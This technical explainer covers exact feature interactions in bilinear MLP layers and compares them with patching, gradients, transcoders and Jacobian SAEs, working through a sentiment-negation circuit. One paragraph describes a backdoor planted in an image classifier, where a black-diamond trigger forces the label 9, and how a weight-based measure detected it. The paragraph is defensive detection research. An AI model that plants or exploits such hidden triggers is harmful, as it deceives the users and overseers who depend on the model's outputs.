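Pearce and colleagues call these the interaction, linear and constant terms. With the extra input that always equals 1, the weights become w′ = (w, b) and v′ = (v, b′). After symmetrising, the larger matrix has bb′ in its bottom-right corner and the entries of ½(b′w + bv) above it in the last column. The factor of ½ cancels in the score because those entries appear again in the last row.

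If the neuron x₁x₂ had biases of 1 and 2, it would compute (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 2). With "not" at 2 and "bad" at 3, the result is 3 × 5 = 15. The interaction contributes 6, the linear terms contribute 4 from "not" and 3 from "bad", and the constant contributes 2. "Not" can now affect the output by itself through its linear term, which doubles when its activation doubles, whereas a self-interaction would quadruple.

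The definition of the extended matrices in Pearce and colleagues' paper contains a misprint. It attaches the second bias, b₂, to both W and V, although W needs b₁. An implementation that followed the misprint would compute the example as (x₁ + 2)(x₂ + 2) and give 20 instead of 15. The workshop paper and the later paper's own appendix give the correct definition.

Normalization and biases are harder to handle together than separately. The interaction terms shrink with r² and the linear terms with r, while the constant does not change, so the relative sizes of the three kinds of term vary from token to token.

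Pearce and colleagues omitted biases from most of their models because the models performed as well without them. A layer without biases has no linear terms, so it gives the same output for x and −x and cannot respond to a single feature in proportion to its strength. They found that this limited the models only in some toy tasks. When models did have biases, they often didn't learn to use them and approximated constants with quadratic patterns instead.

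### From the score to the feature's activation

The SAEs use TopK instead of the ReLU in the published formula, so whether a feature is active depends on the other features' scores as well as its own. A feature with a score of 0.8 is active on a token where the thirtieth-highest score is 0.5 and inactive on a token where the thirtieth-highest score is 0.9, even if the same input features produced its score both times.

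TopK affects only whether a feature is active. It doesn't change the scores of the features it keeps, so their activations equal the scores that the formula describes. Comparing two output features by subtracting their interaction matrices is also exact. Explaining why a feature is in the top 30 may require comparing it with many other features, and the relevant ones change with the input.

Competition can also produce effects that don't appear in any coefficient. Removing an input feature may lower the scores of several output features, letting another output feature into the top 30 even if the removed feature had no interaction with it. Researchers who test a coefficient by patching (changing an activation and rerunning the model) should therefore measure the change in the output feature's score as well as in its activation.

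Normalization doesn't change which features TopK selects, because dividing all scores by the same r² preserves their order. The order can change if the layer has biases or if the SAE subtracts a constant vector from the layer's output before computing the scores.

### One layer at one position

The coefficients describe how a single MLP layer combines pairs of input features at a single position in the text. They do not show where those features came from. Attention has already added information from earlier positions to the layer's input, and the input SAE does not indicate whether a feature came from the current token or through attention.

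In a one-layer model without normalization, interactions can be traced one step further back, to earlier tokens. Pearce and colleagues did this in the workshop paper by multiplying each earlier token's embedding (its initial vector) by the matrix an attention head uses to copy information, and calculating how the result interacts with the current token in the bilinear layer. For one head and the quotation mark as the next token, 99 of the 100 largest weights belonged to a verb of speaking, such as "say" or "shout", followed by a comma or a colon. These weights give the effect the verb would have if the head copied it, but whether the head does so in a given sentence depends on its attention pattern, which can only be found by running the model.

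The calculation also excludes later layers. The MLP's output is added to the residual stream, where it may strengthen or cancel a direction already present. An SAE trained only on the MLP's output, as the label "mlp_out" indicates for these experiments, does not capture this effect. Following a feature through a second bilinear layer would mean multiplying pairs of features by pairs of features, which produces terms in up to four features.

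### Unfamiliar inputs

The interaction matrix Q depends on the training data only through the finished model. The dictionaries also depend on the text used to train the SAEs, and Pearce and colleagues trained each SAE on activations from about 150 million tokens. The workshop paper had presented eigenvectors as having an advantage over SAEs because they don't depend on data or leave unexplained error. Using SAE features to describe the layer's inputs brings back both problems, and the later paper lists its reliance on SAEs trained on a dataset as a limitation.

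Pearce and colleagues nevertheless expect interactions taken from weights to hold up better on unfamiliar inputs than those from other methods, and so to produce more robust circuits. Gradients and substitute models approximate the layer on a sample of text, so they may fail on text unlike the sample. Pearce and colleagues also suggest that one could prove limits on a layer's output by measuring the weights that a circuit leaves out.

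Such a limit is easy to write for an output direction. If a circuit keeps some eigenvectors of Q, and ρ is the largest magnitude among the remaining eigenvalues, the omitted part of the score cannot exceed ρ|x|² for any input x. RMSNorm helps because it fixes the squared norm at n before the gains are applied. The limit may be too loose to be useful, because it allows for an input that lies entirely along the worst omitted direction. It also applies to eigenvectors and needs no input SAE, so it cannot show whether the named input features are the right ones.

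No published experiment seems to have tested whether SAE feature interactions computed from bilinear weights predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs better than gradients or substitute models do. In the closest experiment, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (*When Are Two Networks the Same?*, 2026) compared whole models built from bilinear layers. They trained an image classifier on photographs of house numbers, then inserted a backdoor that made the model classify any image with a small black diamond in one corner as a 9. Comparing the model's outputs on clean images before and after the insertion did not reveal the change, but a similarity measure computed from the weights detected it and traced it to the class 9.

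This supports the general argument that weights contain mechanisms that a sample of inputs may never trigger. It doesn't test feature interactions, since the measure uses no SAEs. The measure also depends on a choice of input distribution, because it equals an average over normally distributed random inputs. That distribution happens to give weight to directions that rarely appear in clean photographs.

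Much about feature interactions depends on how the dictionary behaves on new data, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) examined Gemma 2 features that indicate whether a question is answerable. Good features existed across several datasets, but the standard search procedure failed to find them. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) reports that training an SAE on text foreign to the model makes its features less consistent between random starting points. In image models, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that classifiers did better on unfamiliar images when they used SAE features instead of the original activations, although part of the gain may come from training the SAEs on ImageNet, an image dataset, before fitting the classifier. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*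 (2026) concludes that training for reconstruction does not guarantee how features behave outside the training data. Even on familiar images, its best combination of TopK features reached an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.897, against 0.998 for a linear classifier on the original activations, though the linear classifier had more direct supervision.

On an unfamiliar input, the coefficients stay correct, but the features may reconstruct less of the vector or no longer mean what their labels suggest. Poorer reconstruction is easy to detect because x̂ᵀQx̂ will differ from the full score. A change in a feature's meaning doesn't show up in the calculation, so finding it requires looking at the new inputs on which the feature is active.

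## How patching, gradients and substitute models measure the same interactions

Ordinary MLPs have no table of interaction coefficients, so researchers estimate how features interact by changing activations, computing gradients, or training a simpler model to imitate the layer. These methods also work on a bilinear layer. There the projection formula gives the exact coefficients, so a little algebra shows what each method measures. The formulas below are for the score of a single output feature, and g_ij is the coefficient of input features i and j.

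### Patching a pair of features

The most direct way to measure an interaction is to run the layer four times: with both features present, with each one alone, and with neither. The rest of the input stays the same. If s is the output feature's score, the estimate is

Δ_ij = s(both) − s(i only) − s(j only) + s(neither)

It equals zero if the two features contribute independently. Statisticians use the same difference to measure the interaction between two treatments in an experiment.

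For a bilinear layer, let x₀ be the rest of the input, so that the full input is x₀ + zᵢdᵢ + zⱼdⱼ. Multiplying out xᵀQx gives

s(both) = x₀ᵀQx₀ + (g_ii zᵢ² + 2zᵢ x₀ᵀQdᵢ) + (g_jj zⱼ² + 2zⱼ x₀ᵀQdⱼ) + 2g_ij zᵢzⱼ

Removing feature i eliminates the first bracket and the last term, and removing j eliminates the second bracket and the last term. When the four scores are combined, everything except the last term cancels:

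Δ_ij = 2g_ij zᵢzⱼ

The estimate is twice the coefficient times the two activations, regardless of which other features are active. This follows from Pearce and colleagues' quadratic form for the layer, so it needs no experimental support.

In the negation example, suppose "not" has activation 2, "bad" has 3, and the unrelated feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) has 1. The input is (2.6, 3.8) and the score is 9.88. Without "bad" the score is 2.08, without "not" it is 2.28, and without either it is 0.48. The estimate is 9.88 − 2.08 − 2.28 + 0.48 = 6, the same as when the unrelated feature was absent.

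Bias terms cancel in the same way. So does the SAE's reconstruction error, as long as the researcher subtracts the two features from the original activation and leaves the error in place. The researcher can also replace the features with other values instead of removing them, in which case the estimate is 2g_ij times the product of the two changes.

The identity fails if the patch changes the layer's normalization divisor. Removing a feature that only makes the input vector longer reduces the divisor and raises the score, so patching can show an interaction where the coefficient is zero. Keeping the divisor at its original value prevents this. Because of TopK, the estimate must also use the output feature's score instead of its activation.

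In a ReLU layer, the estimated interaction between two features depends on the context even without normalization. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ − 2), with z₁ = z₂ = 1. If z₃ = 0, all four runs give 0, so the estimated interaction between features 1 and 2 is 0. If z₃ = 1, the neuron outputs 1 with both features and 0 in the other three runs, so the estimate is 1. If z₃ = 2, the four outputs are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the estimate is 0 again. Each estimate is correct for its own value of z₃, so no single number describes the interaction in every context.

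Patching therefore takes a lot of computation in ordinary MLPs. With 30 active features, measuring all 435 pairs takes 466 evaluations of the layer for each token: one with every feature, 30 with one removed and 435 with two removed. The researcher then has to repeat this on many tokens and decide how to average the results. Pairs that never occur together in the sample get no estimate unless the researcher activates them together artificially. In a bilinear layer, a pair's coefficient is the same in every context, so one measurement is enough. Patching is still a useful check on the code there, since it would expose a missing factor of two or forgotten normalization gains.

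### What scores for single features leave out

Because there are so many pairs, most methods give each feature one score. There are three common ways to do it. Ablation removes the feature and records how much the output falls. Gradient times activation multiplies the output's slope with respect to the feature by the feature's activation. Integrated gradients also multiplies a slope by the activation, but uses the average slope as all the features grow together from zero to their actual values. In a bilinear layer, the three scores for feature i are

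ablation: g_ii zᵢ² + 2 Σ g_ij zᵢzⱼ

gradient × activation: 2g_ii zᵢ² + 2 Σ g_ij zᵢzⱼ

integrated gradients: g_ii zᵢ² + Σ g_ij zᵢzⱼ

where each sum runs over the other active features j. Integrated gradients gives half of gradient times activation because the slope of a quadratic grows steadily from zero, so its average is half its final value.

Ablation and gradient times activation give a pair's whole effect, 2g_ij zᵢzⱼ, to both features, so it counts twice in the total. Integrated gradients gives half to each. For the input with "not" at 2, "bad" at 3 and the unrelated feature at 1, the scores are:

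| Feature | Ablation | Gradient × activation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 7.60 | 7.60 | 3.80 |
| "bad" | 7.80 | 7.80 | 3.90 |
| unrelated | 3.88 | 4.36 | 2.18 |
| Total | 19.28 | 19.76 | 9.88 |

Only the integrated gradients values add up to the actual score of 9.88. No column shows that 6 of this comes from the interaction between "not" and "bad", 1.6 and 1.8 from the unrelated feature's interactions with those two, and 0.48 from that feature's interaction with itself.

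Scores for single features generally cannot identify which pairs of features interact. For example, four features that all have activation 1 could produce the output z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ or z₁z₃ + z₂z₄. Each feature has a different partner in the two outputs, but ablation gives every feature a score of 1 in both cases, and integrated gradients gives every feature ½.

A second derivative does identify the partner. In a bilinear layer, differentiating the score with respect to zᵢ and then zⱼ gives 2g_ij at every input. With ReLU, this approach would miss every interaction, because ReLU is made of two straight pieces and its second derivative is zero wherever it exists. Smoother functions such as GELU, which GPT-2 uses, have informative second derivatives, but these change with the input.

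### Sparse feature circuits

*Sparse Feature Circuits* is the best-known use of gradients with SAE features, and it predates the work on bilinear SAE interactions. In that paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) searched for the features that cause a particular behaviour in Pythia-70M, a small open language model. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer, with dictionaries 64 times as large as the activation dimension. They treated the model as a graph whose nodes are feature activations and whose edges connect earlier features to later ones. They also included each SAE's reconstruction error, which made up 1% to 15% of the variance, as a node so that the graph would still account for the whole computation.

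The method starts from pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a measure of the behaviour, here the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node's importance is the change in this measure when its activation on the first input is replaced by its activation on the second. Computing this separately for every feature would take too long, so attribution patching estimates all the changes at once by multiplying the measure's gradient with respect to each node's activation by the change in that activation. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

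Marks and colleagues found this approximation accurate for most nodes, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. They therefore used integrated gradients with ten steps in their experiments. Their formula adds the ten gradients without dividing by ten, so an implementation needs to average them. For a quadratic starting from zero, their steps would give 90% of the exact value, because the ten points lie slightly closer to the start of the path than to its end.

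An edge's weight is the product of three quantities: the gradient of the behaviour with respect to the later feature, the gradient of the later feature with respect to the earlier one, and the change in the earlier feature. If the edge crosses a bilinear layer, the second quantity is 2 Σ g_ij zⱼ, where i is the earlier feature and the sum is over all active features j, including i. The edge therefore combines all of feature i's interactions into one number. In the negation example, "not" and "bad" would both have strong edges to the output feature, and the graph would look the same if either could activate that feature alone.

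The method still identifies compact circuits. On four versions of subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. This gap overstates the advantage of features, since a single error node can carry a whole vector of information, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. When they removed the residual-stream error nodes, performance collapsed. They also measured performance only from layer 2 onwards, because features in earlier layers mostly respond to specific words. The circuit they examined by hand, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", had 86 nodes and explained 21% of the performance. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) has since challenged the assumption that neurons make poor units for circuits.

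Marks and colleagues also used their circuits to make a classifier rely less on gender. They trained it to predict people's professions from data in which gender predicted the answer perfectly, then removed the features that a human judged irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, its accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while its agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. They could do this knowing only which features mattered, not how they combined.

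However, the circuits depend on the chosen inputs. A feature that never changes between the paired sentences gets no weight, even if the behaviour would fail without it. Pearce and colleagues also object that a linear approximation may miss nonlinear computation in the MLP. Their objection applies most strongly to cases like negation, where one feature reverses the effect of another.

### Linear approximations to an MLP

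A related approach uses the gradient of an output feature's score with respect to the MLP's input. At a particular input, the gradient is the direction that would most increase the score, and its dot product with an input feature's decoder direction estimates how strongly that feature drives the output. Researchers tried this in early 2024 on models with one or two layers, hoping that the gradients at different inputs would be similar enough to describe the MLP in general.

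In a bilinear layer, the gradient is 2Qx, which changes with the input. In the negation example, the gradient with respect to "not" is 3 when "bad" is active at 3 and −3 when "good" is active at 3. Averaging over equal numbers of both cases gives zero, as if "not" had no effect. Averaging only over inputs that activate the output feature gives a positive number, because "bad" is present in all of them, but the average does not show that "bad" was necessary.

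The results on small GELU models fit this pattern. For one output feature, the directions from the 24 highest-scoring inputs had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.70, compared with 0.31 for the 24 lowest-scoring inputs. The approximation accurately predicted the effect of adding features on an input that strongly activated the output feature, but did so poorly on an input that did not. In another case, attention appeared irrelevant to a feature under the approximation, but ablating attention showed that it mattered. Dividing by the normalization factor caused further problems, and holding the factor fixed was better for some features but not for others.

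One can also fit a sparse linear map from the input SAE's activations to the output SAE's activations, instead of differentiating the MLP. A fit to Pythia-70M produced readable formulas. One output feature was approximately 0.26 times a feature for "former", plus 0.23 times one for "old", plus 0.10 times one for "young". Another was a feature for words such as "said" minus a feature for "said" after a quotation, which left uses of "said" that don't follow a quotation. The linear map was close in accuracy to a small neural network for 78% to 99% of output features, depending on the layer, though the cut-off for "close" was arbitrary.

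These percentages do not show that interactions are rare, because a test based on average error could classify a pure interaction as linear. Suppose two features each occur on 1% of tokens, independently and with strength 1, and an output feature has a score of 1 only when both occur. The best linear fit without a constant gives each input a weight of about 0.01. When both are present, it predicts about 0.02 instead of 1, but its average squared error is about 0.0001 because the two features seldom coincide. The fit also uses only activations, so it may give weight to an input feature that occurs with the output feature but doesn't influence it.

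### Transcoders

A transcoder replaces the MLP with a substitute whose hidden units are easier to interpret. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed the idea in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, after others had proposed it but not explored it in detail. They wanted to find connections between features that hold for all inputs. Patching one sentence might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but it can't show whether English surnames would also activate it.

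A transcoder has the form of an SAE, with many hidden features, of which only a few are active at a time. The difference is its target. An SAE reconstructs its own input, whereas a transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. Training minimizes

|MLP(x) − TC(x)|² + λ Σ zᵢ

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output, the zᵢ are its feature activations, which a ReLU keeps from being negative, and λ sets how strongly training favours sparsity.

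Researchers can then trace connections between transcoders in different layers. If feature i in an earlier transcoder has the activation zᵢ and the decoder direction dᵢ, and feature k in a later one has the encoder direction eₖ, the direct contribution of i to k at the same token is

zᵢ (dᵢ · eₖ)

The activation depends on the text, but the dot product depends only on the trained transcoders. Multiplying eₖ by every word's embedding similarly shows which words activate the feature directly. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top fragments were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggested that the feature detects surnames, mainly Polish ones.

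Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders for models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. At a given sparsity, replacing the MLP with a transcoder harmed the model's predictions no more than replacing the MLP's output with an SAE's reconstruction, and often less. But they had chosen the learning rate for transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind, they judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable.

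They also tested whether connections alone could reveal what a feature does. Without looking at any text, they traced one GPT-2 feature back to an opening bracket, a surname, a year and a semicolon, and guessed that it responded to semicolons in citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)". The passages that most activated the feature confirmed the guess. In a second test, GPT-2 had to complete "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. Keeping only a few features of a transcoder for one MLP preserved more of the model's ability to do this than keeping the same number of that MLP's neurons. The advantage ended at 24 features, because the twenty-fourth raised the scores of all years equally and made the completions worse.

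The dot product dᵢ · eₖ stays the same on every input, like a bilinear coefficient, but it describes one feature's effect on another. Interactions between inputs arise in the transcoder's ReLU. If activations are 0 or 1, a transcoder feature that computes ReLU(z_not + z_bad − 1) is active only when both inputs are present. Its two weights of 1 are not enough to show this without the bias of −1. With more inputs, interactions depend on context, as in the three-feature example, because one input can determine whether two others interact. A transcoder has the advantage of giving such a combination a single unit, which researchers can label, count and ablate, whereas a bilinear layer represents it as an entry in a matrix.

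As with bilinear coefficients, the largest fixed connections may be between features that have overlapping directions but never occur together. Ruling these out requires running the model.

A transcoder's main weakness is that it only approximates the MLP, and Dunefsky and colleagues warn that its errors may discard important information. Their circuit method also takes attention patterns as given. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) extends the approach beyond text to models trained on data about individual cells.

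### Jacobian SAEs

An output feature may depend on many input features, and neither the projection formula nor sparse feature circuits make these connections between two SAEs sparse. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* by training the input and output SAEs of an MLP together, with a penalty on the connections between them.

They measured the connections with the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that gives the effect of a small change in each input feature on each output feature. Their loss is the sum of the two SAEs' reconstruction errors and

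(λ/k²) Σ |J_ci|

where J_ci is the slope of output feature c with respect to input feature i, and k is the number of features that TopK keeps. Computing every slope would be impractical, since a batch of 1,000 tokens with 32,000 features on each side has about a trillion. But only k features are active on each side, so only k² slopes matter for a token, or 1,024 when k is 32. Farnik and colleagues derived a formula that computes them with three matrix multiplications. Training a pair of SAEs took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for a single ordinary SAE.

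In Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large slopes. At moderate λ, reconstruction became only slightly worse, and automated interpretability scores stayed about the same. Stronger penalties mainly damaged the output SAE. Farnik and colleagues also applied the method to models with random weights, where the slopes were much less sparse. This suggests that the sparsity comes partly from what the model learned and not only from the penalty.

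A slope describes only small changes, so they also examined larger ones. They varied one input feature while keeping the others fixed, and plotted the output feature's activation. Of 10,000 curves, 88% were straight lines and another 10% were straight apart from a jump to zero, probably because TopK switched the output feature off. When they reduced an input feature by 1 (the median activation was 2.5), the slope almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output feature for 97.7% of pairs. They concluded that the MLP is mostly linear when written in terms of these features.

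That conclusion needs a qualification, because varying one feature at a time cannot rule out interactions between features. In a bilinear layer, the score as a function of zᵢ alone is

g_ii zᵢ² + (2 Σ g_ij zⱼ) zᵢ + a constant

If the self-interaction g_ii is small, this is almost a straight line, even if feature i interacts strongly with others. In the negation example, the score depends entirely on interactions, yet it is exactly linear in "not", with a slope of 3 when "bad" is at 3, −3 when "good" is at 3, and 0 when neither is present. Testing for interactions requires comparing a feature's slopes in different contexts or changing two features at once.

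For the same reason, a small slope does not prove that two features are unconnected. Interactions with opposite signs can cancel in the sum, or the necessary partner may be absent from that token. Farnik and colleagues note more generally that sparse connections imply a sparse Jacobian, but not the reverse. They found the pairs with the largest slopes generally interpretable, but thought that interpreting them properly was a subtle problem and left it for later work.

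Their implementation works on one layer at a time and only on GPT-2-style MLPs. They expect it to be fairly easy to extend to gated linear units. For a bilinear layer, one could penalize the coefficients of active pairs directly, so that interactions of opposite sign couldn't cancel.

### Direct comparisons

Pearce and colleagues expect bilinear coefficients to be more reliable than gradients or transcoders, but they report no experiment that compares them on the same model. The papers on sparse feature circuits, transcoders and Jacobian SAEs don't report one either, though the first two came out before Pearce and colleagues' paper. Farnik and colleagues doubt that a meaningful quantitative comparison between their Jacobian SAEs and transcoders is possible yet. Jacobian SAEs show how input features affect output features, whereas a transcoder breaks up the computation inside the MLP.

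In the nearest test, which used ordinary models, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced a weight matrix with the product of two sparse matrices, so that each unit between them reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. Their paper, *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, compares these units with transcoder features in GPT-2 and Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters, on tasks such as choosing a later year or the right pronoun. The losses of the two kinds of replacement differed by at most 0.001 before pruning. With losses matched this closely, the sparse decomposition needed less than 1% as much data as training the transcoders did, and it usually reached the same circuit performance with fewer active connections.

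This is encouraging for methods that start from weights, with the usual caution that Yan and colleagues were testing their own method. It doesn't settle the argument over interactions. Their units are linear and replace individual matrices, so the MLP's nonlinearity remains between them, and the paper doesn't measure the joint effect of two features. Even their standard version uses a small sample of activations, because fitting the weights alone can waste accuracy on directions that the model rarely encounters. (They also offer a version that uses no data.)

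Gradients, transcoders and Jacobian SAEs are much more practical than bilinear coefficients for understanding existing models, because they apply to MLPs that developers already use. But the coefficients are exact, so they could help test the other methods. Researchers could compute the true interactions from a bilinear model's weights and check how well each approximation recovers them, first on text like the training sample and then on text unlike it.

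## The sentiment negation example

Pearce and colleagues present one circuit of SAE feature interactions in detail. The circuit reverses the sentiment of the next word after a negation such as "not". It works much like the two-dimensional negation example, but uses features that SAEs learned from text.

The circuit connects two of the 2,048-feature SAEs on a six-layer, 33-million-parameter model. Pearce and colleagues trained the model on TinyStories, a dataset of short children's stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They first cleaned the dataset, because about 20% of the stories were exact duplicates and some contained strings of stray symbols. Their tokenizer converts text to lower case, splits it at spaces, and has a vocabulary of only 4,096 tokens. This setting is easy for interpretability because the stories use simple words, most of them have an obviously happy or sad turn, and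 "Not" and "not" are the same token.

### The two output features

The circuit computes two SAE features, 1882 and 1179, at the output of the layer 4 MLP. Both are active on negation words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't", but they make different next words more likely. Pearce and colleagues call them the "not-good" and "not-bad" features.

| Feature | Name | Sentiment of the context | Next words it boosts | Example |
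|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1882 | not-good | negative | "good", "safe", "nice" | a ladder that was "not safe" |
| 1179 | not-bad | positive | "bad", "hurt", "sad" | a friendly bee that would "not hurt" anyone |

The names are confusing because the not-good feature makes "good" more likely. Each name is the phrase that the feature helps to complete. In the ladder story, a mother tells her daughter to stay away. The situation is dangerous, so a negative word would fit after "it was", but after "it was not" the word that fits is "safe". A negative context and a negation together therefore activate the feature that boosts positive words. (The output feature in the two-dimensional example responded to "not" and "bad", so its counterpart here is the not-good feature.)

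For each of the two features, the paper's appendix gives six passages that strongly activate it. Those for the not-good feature fit the description well. They describe, for example, a lost train that was not happy, a sick boy who never recovered and a girl who couldn't find her beloved jacket. Three of the six passages for the not-bad feature are about somebody who did not "mind" something. "Mind" is only mildly negative, and "didn't mind" may just be a common phrase in these stories, so this feature could be narrower than its name suggests, though six passages are too few to tell.

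The decoder directions of the two features have a cosine similarity of −0.975, so they are about 13° from exactly opposite. Two random directions in 512 dimensions would usually have a similarity within 0.1 of zero. The layer thus appears to write a single quantity, positive or negative, along one axis. An SAE whose activations can't be negative needs two features to represent that quantity, one for each sign.

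If the encoder directions are also nearly opposite, the two interaction matrices are nearly the same apart from their sign, so one set of interactions explains both features. Pearce and colleagues don't report how similar the encoder directions are, and their detailed analysis covers only the not-good feature.

### The largest interactions

For the not-good feature, Pearce and colleagues examined the part of the interaction matrix that contains the 15 largest interactions. Input features for negative sentiment have strong positive interactions with input features for negation words. Self-interactions are negligible in both groups. The one positive-sentiment feature has interactions of the opposite sign with the negation features, so it lowers the score when it occurs with a negation. The interactions between sentiment and negation features are all far larger than typical cross-interactions,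 which have a standard deviation of 0.004.

Pearce and colleagues compare the pattern to an AND gate, because the output feature needs both kinds of input. A negative context contributes almost nothing without a negation, and a negation contributes almost nothing without a context that has some sentiment. Unlike a logical gate, the layer produces a graded output, and doubling the activation of either feature in a pair doubles the pair's contribution.

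Several features in a group can also be active together. Suppose that the negative-sentiment features have activations s₁, s₂ and so on, that the negation features have activations n₁, n₂ and so on, and that every pair across the two groups has the same coefficient g. If nothing else interacts, the score is

2g (s₁ + s₂ + …)(n₁ + n₂ + …)

Any negative-sentiment feature can therefore combine with any negation feature. This is useful if the SAE has split "negative sentiment" into many specific features, as it seems to have done here.

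The multiplication works only if both kinds of feature are active on the same token. *Bilinear Decomposition* describes the sentiment features as active throughout positive or negative stretches of text and the negation features as active on particular words. When the model reaches "not" in the ladder story, attention has presumably already brought in the information that the situation is bad.

### The input features

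The appendix lists 13 input features that contribute to the circuit. Most have negative labels, such as "crashing and breaking", "nervous / worried", "negative attribute" and "a bad turn". The clearest negation feature is "negation of attribute", which is active in passages about a tunnel that wasn't safe and a box that wasn't just a box.

Other features are harder to classify from their passages. Two of them concern inability, and their passages contain phrases such as "couldn't reach" and "could not fly", which are negations but also describe misfortunes. A feature whose direction combined negative sentiment with negation would supply both factors of the product by itself, so it would have a large self-interaction in the weights. The self-interactions of the features in the two groups are negligible, which implies that each feature supplies mainly one of the factors, even if its passages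 contain both.

A few labels don't fit the sentiment negation interpretation as well. The feature "body parts" is active in passages about hands, feet and fingers, which have no obvious connection to sentiment or negation. Its direction may overlap with that of a relevant feature, or its label may be too literal, since the passages also describe pressing, poking and pinching. The feature "being positive" is active in passages about characters who are weak or scared but still determined, brave or curious, so it doesn't seem to be simply the opposite of negative sentiment. Anyone who wants to rely on the circuit would need to examine these features on many more examples.

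### Why one feature alone cancels

The interaction matrix for the not-good feature has two eigenvalues that stand out from the rest, 0.62 and −0.66. Writing u₊ and u₋ for their eigenvectors and ignoring the other 510 gives

score ≈ 0.62 (u₊·x)² − 0.66 (u₋·x)²

Pearce and colleagues plotted the input features by their cosine similarity to these two eigenvectors. If a feature has similarities p and q, its self-interaction in this approximation is 0.62p² − 0.66q². This is close to zero whenever p and q are about equal in magnitude, whatever their signs. Such a feature lies near one of the plot's two diagonals.

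For two features with similarities p, q and p′, q′, the cross-interaction is 0.62pp′ − 0.66qq′. The two terms cancel if both features lie near the same diagonal and add up if they lie near different ones. The self-interactions are negligible and the cross-interactions are strong, so the sentiment features lie near one diagonal and the negation features near the other.

The following table uses the published eigenvalues with made-up similarities. Negative sentiment has similarities of 0.4 and 0.4, positive sentiment has −0.4 and −0.4, and negation has 0.4 and −0.4. All activations are 1.

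| Active features | u₊·x | u₋·x | Positive term | Negative term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| negative sentiment | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.099 | −0.106 | −0.006 |
| negation | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.099 | −0.106 | −0.006 |
| negative sentiment and negation | 0.8 | 0 | 0.397 | 0 | 0.397 |
| positive sentiment and negation | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.422 | −0.422 |

As in the two-dimensional example, the terms nearly cancel when only one feature is active, but one term remains when a sentiment feature occurs with a negation. If the sentiment is positive, this term is negative, which should activate the not-bad feature instead.

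The paper is inconsistent about which sentiment features cancel in this way. When describing the interactions, it identifies the blue squares in the figure as features that boost negative words, but when explaining the cancellation, it calls them positive-sentiment features. The first description is correct, since the figure's only positive-sentiment feature is the orange triangle. The paper's explanation also includes the claim that adding a negation strongly activates the positive eigenvector, which is true only for negative sentiment.

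The plot includes two directions that don't come from an SAE. One is the difference between the vectors the model uses to score "bad" and "good" as the next word. The other is the MLP's input when the text begins with "not". Pearce and colleagues report that these directions coincide with the clusters of input features. This is good evidence for the labels "sentiment" and "negation" because it doesn't depend on anyone interpreting the passages that activate the features.

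The approximation can also be written as a single product:

0.62 (u₊·x)² − 0.66 (u₋·x)² = (a·x)(b·x)

where a = √0.62 u₊ + √0.66 u₋ and b = √0.62 u₊ − √0.66 u₋. The vectors a and b have the same length and are about 92° apart. With the similarities in the table, negative sentiment has a dot product of 0.64 with a and −0.01 with b, and negation has the reverse. One factor thus measures sentiment and the other measures negation. As far as the two eigenvectors describe the layer, its 2,048 hidden neurons together compute the same function for this output as one neuron that multiplies the two measurements.

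### How closely the two eigenvectors match the feature

Pearce and colleagues compared the two-eigenvector approximation with the actual activation of the not-good feature. The correlation was 0.66 overall and 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. Squaring these values shows that the two eigenvectors explain 44% of the variance overall and 58% when the feature is active. They capture a large part of the feature's behaviour, but the other 510 eigenvectors still matter.

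A correlation also ignores scale. If the approximation were always half the true activation, the correlation would be 1, but removing the two eigenvectors would remove only half of it. The size of the effect matters here because the circuit is supposed to outweigh an existing expectation.

The projections u₊·x and u₋·x use the layer's whole input, including unlisted features and the SAE's reconstruction error, so 0.76 doesn't measure how well the named input features explain the output feature. A test of the named features could sum only the 15 largest interactions, each multiplied by the activations of its two features, and compare the total with the output feature's score. The paper doesn't report this comparison, although it would need no further training.

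### What a causal test would look like

Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked the circuit. The SAEs on the six MLP outputs have 12,288 features in total, so they could have found a clear example even if such examples are rare. The example therefore doesn't show how often SAE features form readable circuits, though the selection doesn't make the coefficients any less correct.

The paper also reports no ablation of the circuit, so it's unknown how much the circuit affects the model's next-word predictions. The MLP adds its output to a residual stream in which the negative context may already favour negative words. Suppose the stream favours "bad" over "good" by 2 units of log-probability, and the circuit shifts this by 1 unit towards "good". The circuit would then have weakened the negative sentiment without reversing it. Other layers may also respond to the negation, and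 the layers after the fourth can change the result.

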